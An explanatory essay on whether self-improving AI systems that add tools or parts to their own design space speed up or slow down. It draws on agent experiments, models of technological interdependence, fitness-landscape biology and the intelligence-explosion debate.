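# Does a self-improving system that enlarges its own design space improve faster or slower?

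## What does it mean for a system to enlarge its own design space?

A self-improving system is a computer program that changes its own code, tools or learning procedure to perform better. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention people needed to make. Nobody could test this argument for decades, and *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) still described software that keeps getting better at improving itself as purely theoretical. Today agents built on language models rewrite the programs they run on and keep the changes that raise their scores.

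Some of these changes go beyond adjusting existing parts and give the agent more designs to choose from. For example, if an agent writes itself a new tool, later versions can use it. One argument is that this slows further progress because each improvement becomes harder to find. The opposite argument is that a richer space contains more improvements and more routes to them. Both sound plausible, partly because "richer" and "slower" are vague in both.

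### A coding agent that gives itself a tool

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a fairly clean case of a system enlarging its own design space. The agent is a language model plus the Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. At first it could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, which is slow and expensive. In each round, the best version so far looked through the records of earlier versions, picked an improvement and wrote it into the agent's code. The result was then scored on a set of benchmarks. The agent soon wrote itself editing tools that change only part of a file, and in round nine it added a symbol locator, which finds where a program defines a given name. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its success rate on fifty real software-repair tasks rose from 17% to 51%. The rise was uneven, with a rate of 27%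 in round 13 and 53% in round 14.

Each of these edits is a *self-modification*: a change a system makes to its own code, structure, tools or learning procedure that persists into later work. An agent that corrects a draft answer and then forgets the correction has not modified itself. *Recursive self-improvement* also requires each improvement to an AI system to help produce the next one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. The editing tools meet this test in principle, since the agent uses them both on other people's code and on its own, but they may not have made the next improvement any easier.

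The *design space* is the set of all designs that the available parts and rules can express. The *reachable set* is the part of that space the system can get to through the changes it can propose. The *search policy* is the rule or learned model that decides which design to try next. The *hit rate* is the probability that one trial, in which the system proposes and tests a single design, yields an improvement. For the coding agent, the parts are its tools, prompts and routines, and the search policy is mostly the language model, which chooses what to change.

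Research on computational creativity offers a formal version of the reachable set. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) uses notation from earlier work, in which a system starts from some initial designs *B* and repeatedly applies its search strategy *Q*. The designs it can reach in *m* steps are all those in *B*, *Q*(*B*), *Q*(*Q*(*B*)) and so on, up to *m* applications. A search can therefore fail because the space contains no good designs or because the strategy never reaches the ones it contains. In the second case, new parts may open a route to the good designs or may just add more designs to search through.

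Python can express any program, so the symbol locator was in the coding agent's design space from the start, and a long enough overwrite would have produced it. Adding the locator let short edits accomplish more, because a design that once needed a long stretch of new code now needs a single call. For an agent written in a general-purpose language, then, enlargement mostly means a larger reachable set, or a larger space of designs below some limit on length. In a system that can only combine a fixed list of operations, a new operation makes designs possible that were impossible before.

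### Tuning, enlarging and searching differently

The coding agent is tuning within a fixed space when it rewords a prompt or raises a time limit. It adds a part when it writes a symbol locator, and it changes its search policy when it changes how it decides what to try next.

Biologists and artificial-life researchers draw a similar line between tuning and enlargement. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, calls a novelty exploratory when it recombines existing components or changes their values, as when a new vertebrate species has a different number of vertebrae. Expansive and transformational novelties, such as the first appearance of winged flight, enlarge the space. Taylor also cautions that a larger genome can specify a more complicated organism only if the extra genes can specify new traits. Similarly, a larger set of tools need not let a system do more.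 In the tests reported in *CUAWright* (2026), a computer-using agent created 776 executable files during its tasks and ran only 192 of them, about a quarter, more than once.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example of a change of search policy. In its system, AIDE², an inner agent improves code for a research task, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent. The original inner agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. After the outer agent had revised it several times, it spread its trials over five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and at every fifth step it tried to improve the best solution so far under a different strategy. It could still write the same programs, but it tried them in a different order.

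One edit can do several of these jobs. The symbol locator is a new part, but the agent can also use it to read its own code, so it may affect which self-modification the agent finds next. *SelfSearch* (2026) points out more generally that when the same agent does the tasks and the improving, a revision to its tools can change how it makes later improvements. An experiment that adds tools and then measures progress therefore tends to mix the effects of a larger design space and a better search.

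### Three factors in the rate of improvement

One piece of bookkeeping helps to keep such effects apart:

**rate of improvement = trials per unit of time × hit rate × average gain per hit**

This is true by definition, so it can't show on its own whether enlargement speeds a system up or slows it down. It is useful because anyone who claims either effect has to say which factor changes.

In eight days, the outer agent in AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them were hits, meaning they beat the best version so far, and together they raised its grade from 0.703 to 0.778. That is 12.4 trials a day, a hit rate of 7.1% and an average gain of 0.0107 per hit, which multiply to a gain of about 0.0094 a day. The hits came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so two were in the first six proposals and five in the remaining 93. Seven hits are too few to fit a curve to, and two further runs produced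 only two and four. Still, hits should be expected to become somewhat less frequent, because each one raises the grade that the next has to beat.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent ran 700 trials in two days on the training code of a small language model. It found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. The hit rate was under 3%, less than half that of AIDE², and each improvement added roughly half a per cent to training speed on average, but the agent ran 350 trials a day. Because the agent was improving another model and not itself, these figures describe search in general and can't show the effect of recursion.

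Adding parts can push each factor either way:

- **Trials per unit of time.** Better tools can make each trial quicker. The coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues averaged 130 seconds per benchmark problem at the start and 104 seconds in round 12. In round two, though, it needed 151.
- **Hit rate.** A new part may bring good designs within a single step. It also adds bad ones, and if the parts depend heavily on one another, a change that helps in one place can spoil something elsewhere.
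- **Gain per hit.** *ToolSmith* (2026) let a search agent generate new tools and admitted those that passed verification. The admitted tools raised its score by 2.20 percentage points on familiar kinds of task and by 1.33 on unfamiliar ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that tools added without such checks can make an agent more brittle. And if the options multiply faster than the tests can judge them, some apparent hits will be luck.

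### Why size alone decides nothing

Suppose a system has a space of a million designs, of which 1,000 are better than its current one. A blind search, which picks designs at random, has a hit rate of 1 in 1,000. The system then adds parts until the space holds a billion designs.

| Space | Designs | Better designs | Search | Hit rate | Average trials per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 million | 1,000 | blind | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
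| Enlarged, equally dense | 1 billion | 1 million | blind | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Enlarged, thinner | 1 billion | 10,000 | blind | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Enlarged, guided | 1 billion | 10,000 | policy finds a region where 1 in 100 is better | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The thinner space contains ten times as many improvements as the original, but blind search in it is a hundred times slower because its speed depends on the fraction of designs that are improvements. If the old space has *N* designs and *M* improvements, and the enlargement adds *n* designs and *m* improvements, this fraction rises exactly when *m*/*n* is greater than *M*/*N*, meaning that improvements are denser in the added region than in the old space. Most arguments that enlargement slows a system down rest on the assumption, sometimes unstated, that they are sparser there.

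Guidance can reverse this. With a policy that finds the good region, the same space, where good designs are rare, gives a hit rate ten times that of the original. But if choosing designs this way makes every trial take ten times as long, the first factor, the rate of trials, falls tenfold and cancels the advantage.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, show that the number of tools and the guidance for choosing among them have separate effects on a real agent's accuracy. They expanded the agent's collection from 30 tools to 240 while keeping the tasks the same. When the model saw every tool, its accuracy fell to 34.5%. When it saw a short selection, based on how much each tool's past output had supported the model's answers, accuracy stayed at 53.8% or above. The parallel with self-improvement is loose because these are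 scores on ordinary tasks, not hit rates for self-improvement, but both involve choosing from a growing set of options. In a separate test with fifteen tools, poor guidance was worse than none. One model scored 69.6% when it saw all the tools, 82.9% with the learned selection, and 19.3% when the selection was based on keyword matches between the request and the tool descriptions.

### Faster when?

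"Faster or slower" can refer to the rate of improvement over the next few trials, the rate after many rounds, or the quality of the best design the system can ever reach. Measuring the effect on any of these requires comparing the system with the added parts to the same system without them, given the same resources.

The answers can differ. Suppose each hit in the original million designs lands in the middle of the better ones, so that half of them are still better than the new design. The first hit takes about 1,000 trials, the next 2,000, then 4,000. After seven hits, only about eight better designs remain, and the eighth hit takes about 128,000 trials. At the start, moving to a space where 1 design in 100,000 is better would have cut the hit rate a hundredfold. If the system can make a move with those odds after the seventh hit, the next hit takes about 100,000 trials, slightly fewer than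 it would have taken in the original space. So an enlargement that would slow improvement early can speed it up later, and a short experiment on a fresh system may well miss this.

If every old design is still available, enlarging the space cannot lower its ceiling, meaning the quality of the best design in it. The best design the system can reach may still be worse, because a policy that searches the new region may run out of time before it finds what it would have found in the old one. A fixed space can also have a low ceiling that the system reaches almost at once. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

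For the question about many rounds it helps to have a test that applies to a single round. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes one under the name *recursive gain*. A system must first have helped to produce its successor. The successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer would need, or a larger one with the same work and the same outside information. In simplified notation, write *w*ₜ(*q*) for the least work with which version *t* can achieve a gain of size *q*, with outside information held fixed. The first form of the test is then

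*w*ₜ₊₁(*q*) < *w*ₜ(*q*).

The gain *q* is always measured relative to the version that produced the step, because a fixed target gets closer as a system improves. A coding agent at 50% will find it easier to reach 53% than an agent at 17% will, but that does not show that gaining three points now takes less work. A searcher's average work per hit is the work per trial divided by the hit rate, so an enlargement helps that searcher when this ratio falls for gains of the same size.

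If work comes in whole steps and a given gain initially takes *w*₀ steps, that number can fall at most *w*₀ − 1 times in a row. A longer chain has to move on to larger gains or draw on different amounts of outside information. Sunehag also points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time while each comparable improvement takes more work, as long as the resources used grow fast enough. Trials per day then increase without recursive gain, and growth equations describe how such growth unfolds over time.

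AIDE² shows how hard the test is to run. The same human-built agent proposed every rewrite in the eight-day run, so the rising grade could not show whether the improved agents were better at improving agents. To check this, Srikanth and colleagues put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent that had produced it. Both started from the same agent to be improved, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps, while the human-built one took roughly 40, which would be a sizeable recursive gain if it held up. The team calls the result inconclusive because there were so few runs, and says that more would cost too much.

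## Why would a more complex system be harder to improve?

Few self-improving systems have run long enough to show whether enlargement slows them down. The case for a slowdown therefore rests mostly on argument, and on models that biologists and engineers built for other purposes. The full argument has four steps, and different authors lean on different ones:

1. Improving a system makes it more complex. It gains parts, rules and special cases.
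2. Complexity brings *interdependence*, the degree to which changing one part of a design forces or spoils changes in other parts.
3. Interdependence lowers the hit rate or makes each trial cost more, because the system has to rebuild and retest more after every change.
4. The ability that the system has gained does not make up for this.

The argument that a more complex system is harder to improve can fail at each step. For example, a coding agent that adds a symbol locator has one more part, but if the rest of its code never calls the locator, a bad edit to it won't break anything else.

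### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave the idea its best-known name, the "complexity brake". In *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011), they responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machine intelligence would overtake ours by 2045. They argued that such software would require a deep understanding of human cognition, and that the complexity brake slows the growth of this understanding. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in more and more complex ways. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they gave the example of the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation.

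The brake that Allen and Greaves describe slows the people doing the research, because each discovery about the brain takes more work than the last. Their argument doesn't depend on improvement adding complexity, since studying the brain doesn't make it more complex. They also give few numbers, and AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary of their article, objects that nobody can tell from qualitative claims about slow progress whether research will reach a given point by a given date. Researchers have since built very capable language models without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

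In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to speed up its own development, but expects friction to keep the trend closer to a straight line than to an exponential. One source of friction is that leading models are very complex to build and becoming more so. His best example is post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He puts over 90% of the difficulty in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other tasks. The model's skills are interdependent, so improving one can worsen another. Agents do well at raising a single score, whereas good researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert writes from experience and offers no measurements, so the post is better evidence that interdependence is a problem in AI development than that the problem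 is growing.

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for building neural networks, had made a more general claim in a 2017 essay, writing that "a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them". In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why this didn't also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He also inferred from the growth of hominid brains over the last few million years that extra brain had been increasingly beneficial. The comparison with chimpanzees rules out the idea that coordination problems stop all progress. It is weaker evidence against a slowdown, because evolution had an enormous number of trials and nobody knows how many each improvement took.

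### The arithmetic of interdependence

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a solvable model of how interdependence leads to a falling success rate for attempted improvements. A technology has *n* parts, each with a cost, and the aim is to lower the total cost. Each part affects *d* parts, counting itself. Each attempt picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and the *d* − 1 other parts it affects. The new costs replace the old ones only if their sum is lower.

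In the simplest case, the system has a single part, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost uniformly between 0 and 1, which replaces the current cost only if it is lower. If the current cost is *c*, a new draw is lower with probability *c*, and the lower draws average *c*/2, so the expected fall per attempt is *c* × *c*/2. Improvements become rarer and smaller as the cost falls, and the cost after *t* attempts is roughly proportional to 1/*t*.

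With *d* linked parts, an attempt succeeds only if the new draws add up to less than the current sum *s*. The successful combinations fill one corner of a *d*-dimensional cube, so the probability of success is *s*^*d*/*d*! for sums up to 1. That corner is a smaller share of the cube when *d* is larger. If every part has already fallen to a tenth of its maximum cost, a lone part improves on one attempt in 10, while five linked parts improve on one in 3,840.

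Some parts are harder to improve than others, so the model includes a difficulty *γ*: the chance of drawing a cost below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*^*γ*. Let *c* now stand for the total cost. The hit rate is then proportional to *c*^(*γd*) and the average gain per hit to *c*, and multiplying the two gives

expected fall in *c* per attempt ≈ *K* × *c*^(*γd* + 1),

where *K* is a constant. The solution is

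*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) × (1 + *t*/*t*₀)^(−1/(*γd*)).

After a slow start, whose length *t*₀ sets, cost falls roughly as *t*^(−1/(*γd*)). To halve the cost, the total number of attempts has to grow by a factor of 2^(*γd*). With *γ* = 1 this gives:

| Parts that change together (*d*) | Hit rate when each part costs a tenth of its maximum | Growth in total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
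| 1 | 1 in 10 | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 8 times |
| 5 | 1 in 3,840 | 32 times |

Suppose a technology is well past the slow start after 1,000 attempts. Halving its cost then takes another 1,000 attempts if *d* = 1, but another 31,000 if *d* = 5. With *d* = 5, the next halving takes almost a million more.

The number of parts, *n*, does not appear in the exponent. Doubling *n* doubles *t*₀, and with it the attempts needed to reach any given fraction of the starting cost, but it doesn't change the factor by which attempts must grow to halve the cost again. In this model, an agent with 500 tools that don't affect one another slows down no more steeply than an agent with five such tools. The result supports the claim that interdependence lowers the hit rate, but not the claim that complexity increases interdependence, because *n* can grow while *d* stays the same.

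In most real designs, some parts are more interdependent than others. A part can improve whenever any group of parts that change together and include it improves, so the smallest such group determines how fast it improves, and the slowest part limits the whole design. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which one part could change only along with at least three others, while every other part could change alone or with a single neighbour. That one part came to make up most of the total cost, and the cost stayed flat for long periods between occasional large drops. Adding a part can even help, because a new part that affects only itself and the slowest part would give the slowest part an easier way to improve.

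The attempts in this model are blind, and its designers expect an intelligent engineer to do better. The model also keeps its network of dependencies fixed, whereas a system that adds tools keeps changing its network. Still, data from real technologies give some support to the model's main prediction. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, compared 27 technologies, including batteries, aircraft and MRI scanners, whose performance had improved by 3 to 65% a year. To estimate interdependence, they counted six words that signal conflicts between parts, such as "prevent" and "overcome", in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster, as the model predicts. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it ranged from 0.41 to 0.81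 in twenty random subsets of 14 technologies. That leaves over two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and counting words is a crude way to measure how parts interact.

### Rugged landscapes

In the McNerney model, a search can always make progress if it continues long enough. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, in *The Origins of Order* (1993), explored a model in which a search can get stuck. A design in this *NK model* has *N* parts, each of them on or off. A part's contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of *K* other parts, and each combination of these settings is assigned a random contribution between 0 and 1. The value of the design is the average of its parts' contributions. The search flips one part at a time and keeps the flip if the value rises.

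With *K* = 0, each part has a better setting however the others are set, so there is a single peak and the search always reaches it. In a design with 20 parts, about half start in the wrong setting, so roughly 10 of the 20 possible flips improve the design at first, then 9, then 8. The hit rate falls even without interdependence, because each improvement leaves one fewer to find.

With *K* = 19, a single flip changes every contribution. About 50,000 of the roughly one million possible designs are local peaks, meaning that no single flip improves them. The search usually gets stuck on one of these peaks after a few hits. Until then, the expected wait roughly doubles with each hit, as in the earlier example of a million designs.

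If *K* grows along with *N*, the peaks the search reaches sink towards the value of an average design. If *K* stays small, they do not, and in Kauffman's simulations a few links per part led to slightly higher peaks than no links. The NK model therefore also supports the claim that interdependence, rather than the number of parts, lowers the hit rate. However, the search gets stuck because it changes one part at a time. An agent that rewrites several files in one edit can escape a local peak, although it has far more combinations to choose from.

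### The cost of complexity in biology

Evolutionary biologists have an older model of the same problem, along with some data that bear on it. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its *n* traits. Its ideal form is another point, at distance *z*. A mutation is a step of length *r* in a random direction, and it helps if it ends closer to the ideal. For large *n*, the chance of this is about

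1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If steps are a fifth as long as the distance to the ideal, the chance is about 31% with 25 traits, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400. When there are many dimensions, most directions run almost sideways to the target, and a sideways step ends slightly further away.

In *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* (2000), H. Allen Orr combined this hit rate with the chance that a helpful mutation spreads through the population and the benefit it brings. He found that the speed of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/*n*, so an organism with ten times as many traits adapts at most a tenth as fast when its mutations are the same size. Smaller mutations would help more often but bring less benefit each time.

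Orr's result supports the claim that interdependence slows progress, but it assumes that interdependence grows with complexity. In the model, every mutation affects every trait, which amounts to setting *d* equal to *n*. Biologists disagree about whether this is true of living things.

Cooper, Ostrowski and Travisano (2007) found that deleting a yeast gene tended to do more harm when the deletion altered more traits, as Fisher's picture would suggest. But in mice, Wagner and colleagues (2008) found that most of the genome regions they linked to skeletal traits affected only a small share of those traits. Regions that affected more traits also had larger effects on each trait, which conflicts with the assumption of a fixed step length. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) saw a similar pattern in yeast, nematode worms and mice, and calculated that organisms of intermediate complexity should adapt fastest.

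These findings may not remove the disadvantage of complexity. Welch and Waxman (2003) had already worked out that confining each mutation to a subset of traits reduces this disadvantage only to a limited extent. A smaller group of traits is closer to its own optimum, so a mutation of the same size overshoots about as often as one that affects every trait. Hill and Zhang (2012) questioned the data. Whether a gene counts as affecting a trait depends on a statistical threshold, and they showed that a model in which every gene affects every trait, by varying amounts, can produce much the same results. Orr had to assume how many traits each mutation affects, but a self-improving program could measure the equivalent by counting how many of its test results change when it edits one part.

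### Can the added ability make up for it?

In all of these models, the searcher stays the same while improvements become harder to find. A self-improving system also becomes a better searcher, and the McNerney formula gives an idea of how much better it would have to be. For cost to keep halving at regular intervals, the number of attempts per day has to grow by a factor of 2^(*γd*) with each halving. If *γ* = 1, attempts per day have to double each time when *d* = 1 and grow 32-fold when *d* = 5. A system that learned to choose its attempts well would need fewer.

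The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and pointed to how much more Alan Turing designed than an average person. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very early history of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that the proportion holds after many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and yet much worse at designing intelligent systems.

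The novelist Ramez Naam took the opposite view to Chalmers in two 2014 posts. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure follows if the effort available grows in proportion to intelligence, so two units of effort produce an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. The essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could simply copy itself and have a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam's follow-up post has a more sensible version of the argument, in which each fixed amount of computation produces a smaller increase in intelligence than the last. Gwern replies that nothing keeps the amount fixed, since an AI that needs more computation for its next step can try to get more.

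Naam also cited problems that take steeply growing amounts of computation to solve exactly, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Gwern objects that results of this kind usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that some rest on conjectures that could prove false. Good approximations often take far less computation, and researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Gwern also notes that humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats and, though each added neuron probably helped less, still reached the moon. In much of this argument, Gwern accepts that improvement gets harder and denies only that the results would be unimpressive, which leaves open how fast a self-improving system would improve.

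Even a much more able system may have to wait for something it can't speed up. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can go faster and the rest can't, so the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Lambert expects a similar limit on running many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, but few people could think up 300 tasks a day. Similar agents also tend to come up with similar solutions, so some of the extra trials are repeats.

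Chollet's essay had also predicted that bottlenecks would squash self-improvement. Yudkowsky answered that intelligent agents look for ways round bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially. But the economy could grow this way even if each improvement took more effort, because the number of people and machines at work has grown too. Yudkowsky did accept that bottlenecks could limit progress, and guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster, without faster computers, might speed it up only fiftyfold. By the arithmetic Thorstad used, this means that about 2% of the work can't go faster, compared with 10% in his example.

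Thorstad also expects a slowdown for a reason that does not involve complexity. Good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. For example, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad accepts that AI should cope better than people with one cause of this, the growing stock of knowledge that a researcher has to master. But he calls the underlying depletion "a feature of problems, not agents", so more capable researchers would still face it. This argument assumes that the supply of ideas is not replenished, whereas a system that adds parts also adds possible designs, some of which may be easy to find.

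## When does a larger design space make improvement easier?

A system that adds parts may also add improvements that are easy to find, depending on how the new parts fit with the old ones and how the system searches. Researchers have described several ways extra parts or parameters can help a search, each with limits.

### Routes around a local peak

In 1990 the biophysicist Michael Conrad argued that a local peak, like those that trap a search in the NK model, may stop being a peak when the space gains dimensions, because a change along a new dimension may lead uphill. He called such a route an *extra-dimensional bypass*.

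Suppose a design has two slots, each holding part A or part B. The search changes one slot at a time and picks at random among the changes that raise the score. An engineer then adds a third part, C, which fits only the first slot:

| First slot | Score with A in second slot | Score with B in second slot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 50 |
| C (new) | 32 | 40 |

Without C, the design AA is a local peak. Both of its neighbours score lower, although BB, two changes away, scores higher at 50. With C, the search can go from AA to CA to CB to BB, and the score rises at every step. This route takes three changes instead of two.

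If CB scored 0 instead of 40, CA would be a new local peak. Before the design space was enlarged, a search starting at BA moved to AA or BB with equal probability and ended with an average score of 40. In the larger space it can also move to CA, and if it moves to AA it continues to CA. It therefore ends at CA, which scores 32, two times in three, and its average falls to 38. The search does worse even though every old design is still available with the same score.

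In 1997 the evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets studied a "holey" landscape, in which each design either works or fails. If a design has *L* parts with two options each, and a fraction *p* of all designs work, then a working design has on average *pL* working neighbours, which differ from it in one part. With *p* at 1%, that is 0.1 neighbours for ten parts and 10 for a thousand. Once the average is clearly above one, many of the working designs form a single network, and a population can cross the space without passing through a design that fails. *Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) similarly reports that, on several kinds of model landscape, the chance of at least one uphill route to the best design approaches certainty as the number of parts grows.

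Gavrilets's argument works only if *p* doesn't fall too quickly as parts are added. If each new part had an even chance of breaking the design, *p* would halve every time while the number of neighbours rose by only one. Local peaks also don't disappear in practice. *Predicting Evolution and Visualizing High–dimensional Fitness Landscapes* cites growing evidence that real landscapes have many of them.

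Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, looked for bypasses in a real protein by varying four positions, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids, for a total of 160,000 variants. They examined about 20,000 cases in which neither of two changes led uphill alone but both together did. A third amino acid at one of the two positions opened a way round in over 40% of these cases, and a change at another position did so in fewer than 20%. Fifteen peaks outperformed the natural protein. When every step had to bring the protein closer to the peak, 34% of variants had an uphill route to all fifteen, and when indirect routes counted too, 93% did. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, found 514 peaks among more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme, and many uphill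 routes to the highest ones.

A search may still not take these routes. In *Adaptive landscapes across multiple scales*, Srivastava (2024) simulated searches that took random uphill steps through designs with four slots, and raised the number of options per slot from 5 to 20. The best design stayed the same throughout, so it couldn't explain the differences in results. On landscapes where neighbouring designs had unrelated scores, more options led to better final designs. With 20 options per slot, a peak has to beat 76 neighbours instead of the 16 it has with 5, so the peaks are higher. On fairly smooth landscapes, more options led to worse final designs, because most of the new peaks were low and trapped the search.

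On three real protein landscapes, including the one that Wu and colleagues had measured, the extra options multiplied the routes to the best design but made little difference to where searches ended. They clearly helped only in an artificial test on two of these landscapes, where Srivastava kept the number and location of the peaks fixed. So a system stuck on a rugged landscape has the most to gain from new options, while one already climbing smoothly may do worse with them.

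A route can also be too long to use. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) discusses an artificial landscape with 120 parts and only one peak. A search that made one successful change every second would take longer than the age of the universe to reach that peak. Nobody knows whether such landscapes are common outside mathematics.

### Extra parameters and faster training

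Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) showed in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* that extra parameters can speed up training even when they don't let the network compute anything new.

In a linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A stack of these layers can compute only what a single matrix can, so any difference in speed comes from how training updates the parameters. In the smallest case, a single parameter *w* becomes the product of two parameters, *w*₁ and *w*₂. If the two are equal, a small gradient step on them moves *w* about 2|*w*| times as far as a step on *w* itself would. The step is a fiftieth of its usual size when *w* is 0.01 and twenty times its usual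 size when *w* is 10. If *w* starts near zero, training is therefore slow at first and speeds up as *w* moves away from zero.

Arora and colleagues proved that a network with *N* layers and one output trains like a single layer with two changes. The steps are scaled by a power of the overall size of the weights, and the component of each step along the direction travelled so far counts *N* times. The proof assumes that the steps are small and that the starting weights match across layers, as they roughly do when all of them are close to zero. They also proved that, with three or more layers, adding a penalty term to the original error cannot produce the same effect. They did not prove that extra layers speed up training in general, and their bound on the speed-up covers only a special case with two parameters whose targets differ greatly in size.

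The gain in that case comes from steps that get larger during training. Suppose the error grows with the fourth power of the distance to the target, and one parameter has to reach 100 while the other has to reach 1. The learning rate must be low enough to stop the first from overshooting, so the second moves by at most 0.0002 in its first step. In the two-layer version, steps get larger once the first parameter is near 100, and the second then moves faster.

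In their experiments on 2,565 gas-sensor readings, two or three layers trained much faster than one with this fourth-power error, but slightly slower with the usual squared error. Three layers also beat AdaGrad and AdaDelta, two methods that adjust step sizes automatically. Adam, another such method, was considerably faster than the extra layers, and combining the two was faster still. A network of eight layers that started near zero was still stuck after 100,000 steps, because the product of eight small matrices is almost zero. Starting each layer close to the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, solved this problem. In a small non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits, replacing two of the matrices with pairs of matrices added about 15% more parameters and made training considerably faster.

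Later theory showed that adding linear layers doesn't always speed up training. Ohad Shamir proved in 2019 that when a network is just a product of single numbers with standard random starting values, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with depth. In the same year, Simon Du and Wei Hu proved that deep linear networks train efficiently if their layers are wide enough. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) still presents added linear layers as a practical way to speed up the training of non-linear networks.

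This speed-up depends on the gradient, which gives a direction for every parameter, including new ones. Blind search doesn't get the same benefit because it has only a score to go on. If it nudges 10,000 parameters in a random direction, typically only about 1% of the nudge lies along the gradient, and this share shrinks as parameters are added. Computer programs are even harder to search blindly, because a small edit seldom has a small effect. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) describes how R. M. Friedberg tried to evolve programs by random mutation in 1959. No progress was possible because the mutations effectively randomised what the programs did. Splitting one line of such a program into two equivalent lines adds another place where mutations can occur, but doesn't indicate which mutation would help.

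### Dimensions that hardly matter

Blind search can still work in many dimensions if only a few affect the score much. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio studied this property, *low effective dimension*, in the settings that engineers choose before training a neural network, such as the learning rate. Engineers often tried these settings on a grid. With two settings and nine trials, a grid tests three values of each, so if only one setting matters, six of the trials repeat values of it that were already tested. Nine random trials test nine different values of that setting. With seven settings, a grid of three values each takes 2,187 trials and still tests only three values of the one that matters.

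Adding an irrelevant setting does not slow random search, because it multiplies the number of possible designs and the number of improvements by the same factor. Sixty random trials have a 95% chance of finding a design in the best 5%, however many settings there are.

Bergstra and Bengio found that random search matched or beat grid search on neural networks in a fraction of the computing time. Given the same computing time as grid search, it found better models by searching a larger space that was less promising on average. On an early type of deep network with 32 settings, random search did as well as a careful mix of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets and better on one. Only a few settings mattered on most data sets, but these differed from one data set to another, so removing settings in advance would have been risky.

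A larger design space makes improvement easier only if most values of each new setting do no harm. If only one value in ten leaves the system working, adding three such settings makes a random trial a thousand times less likely to succeed.

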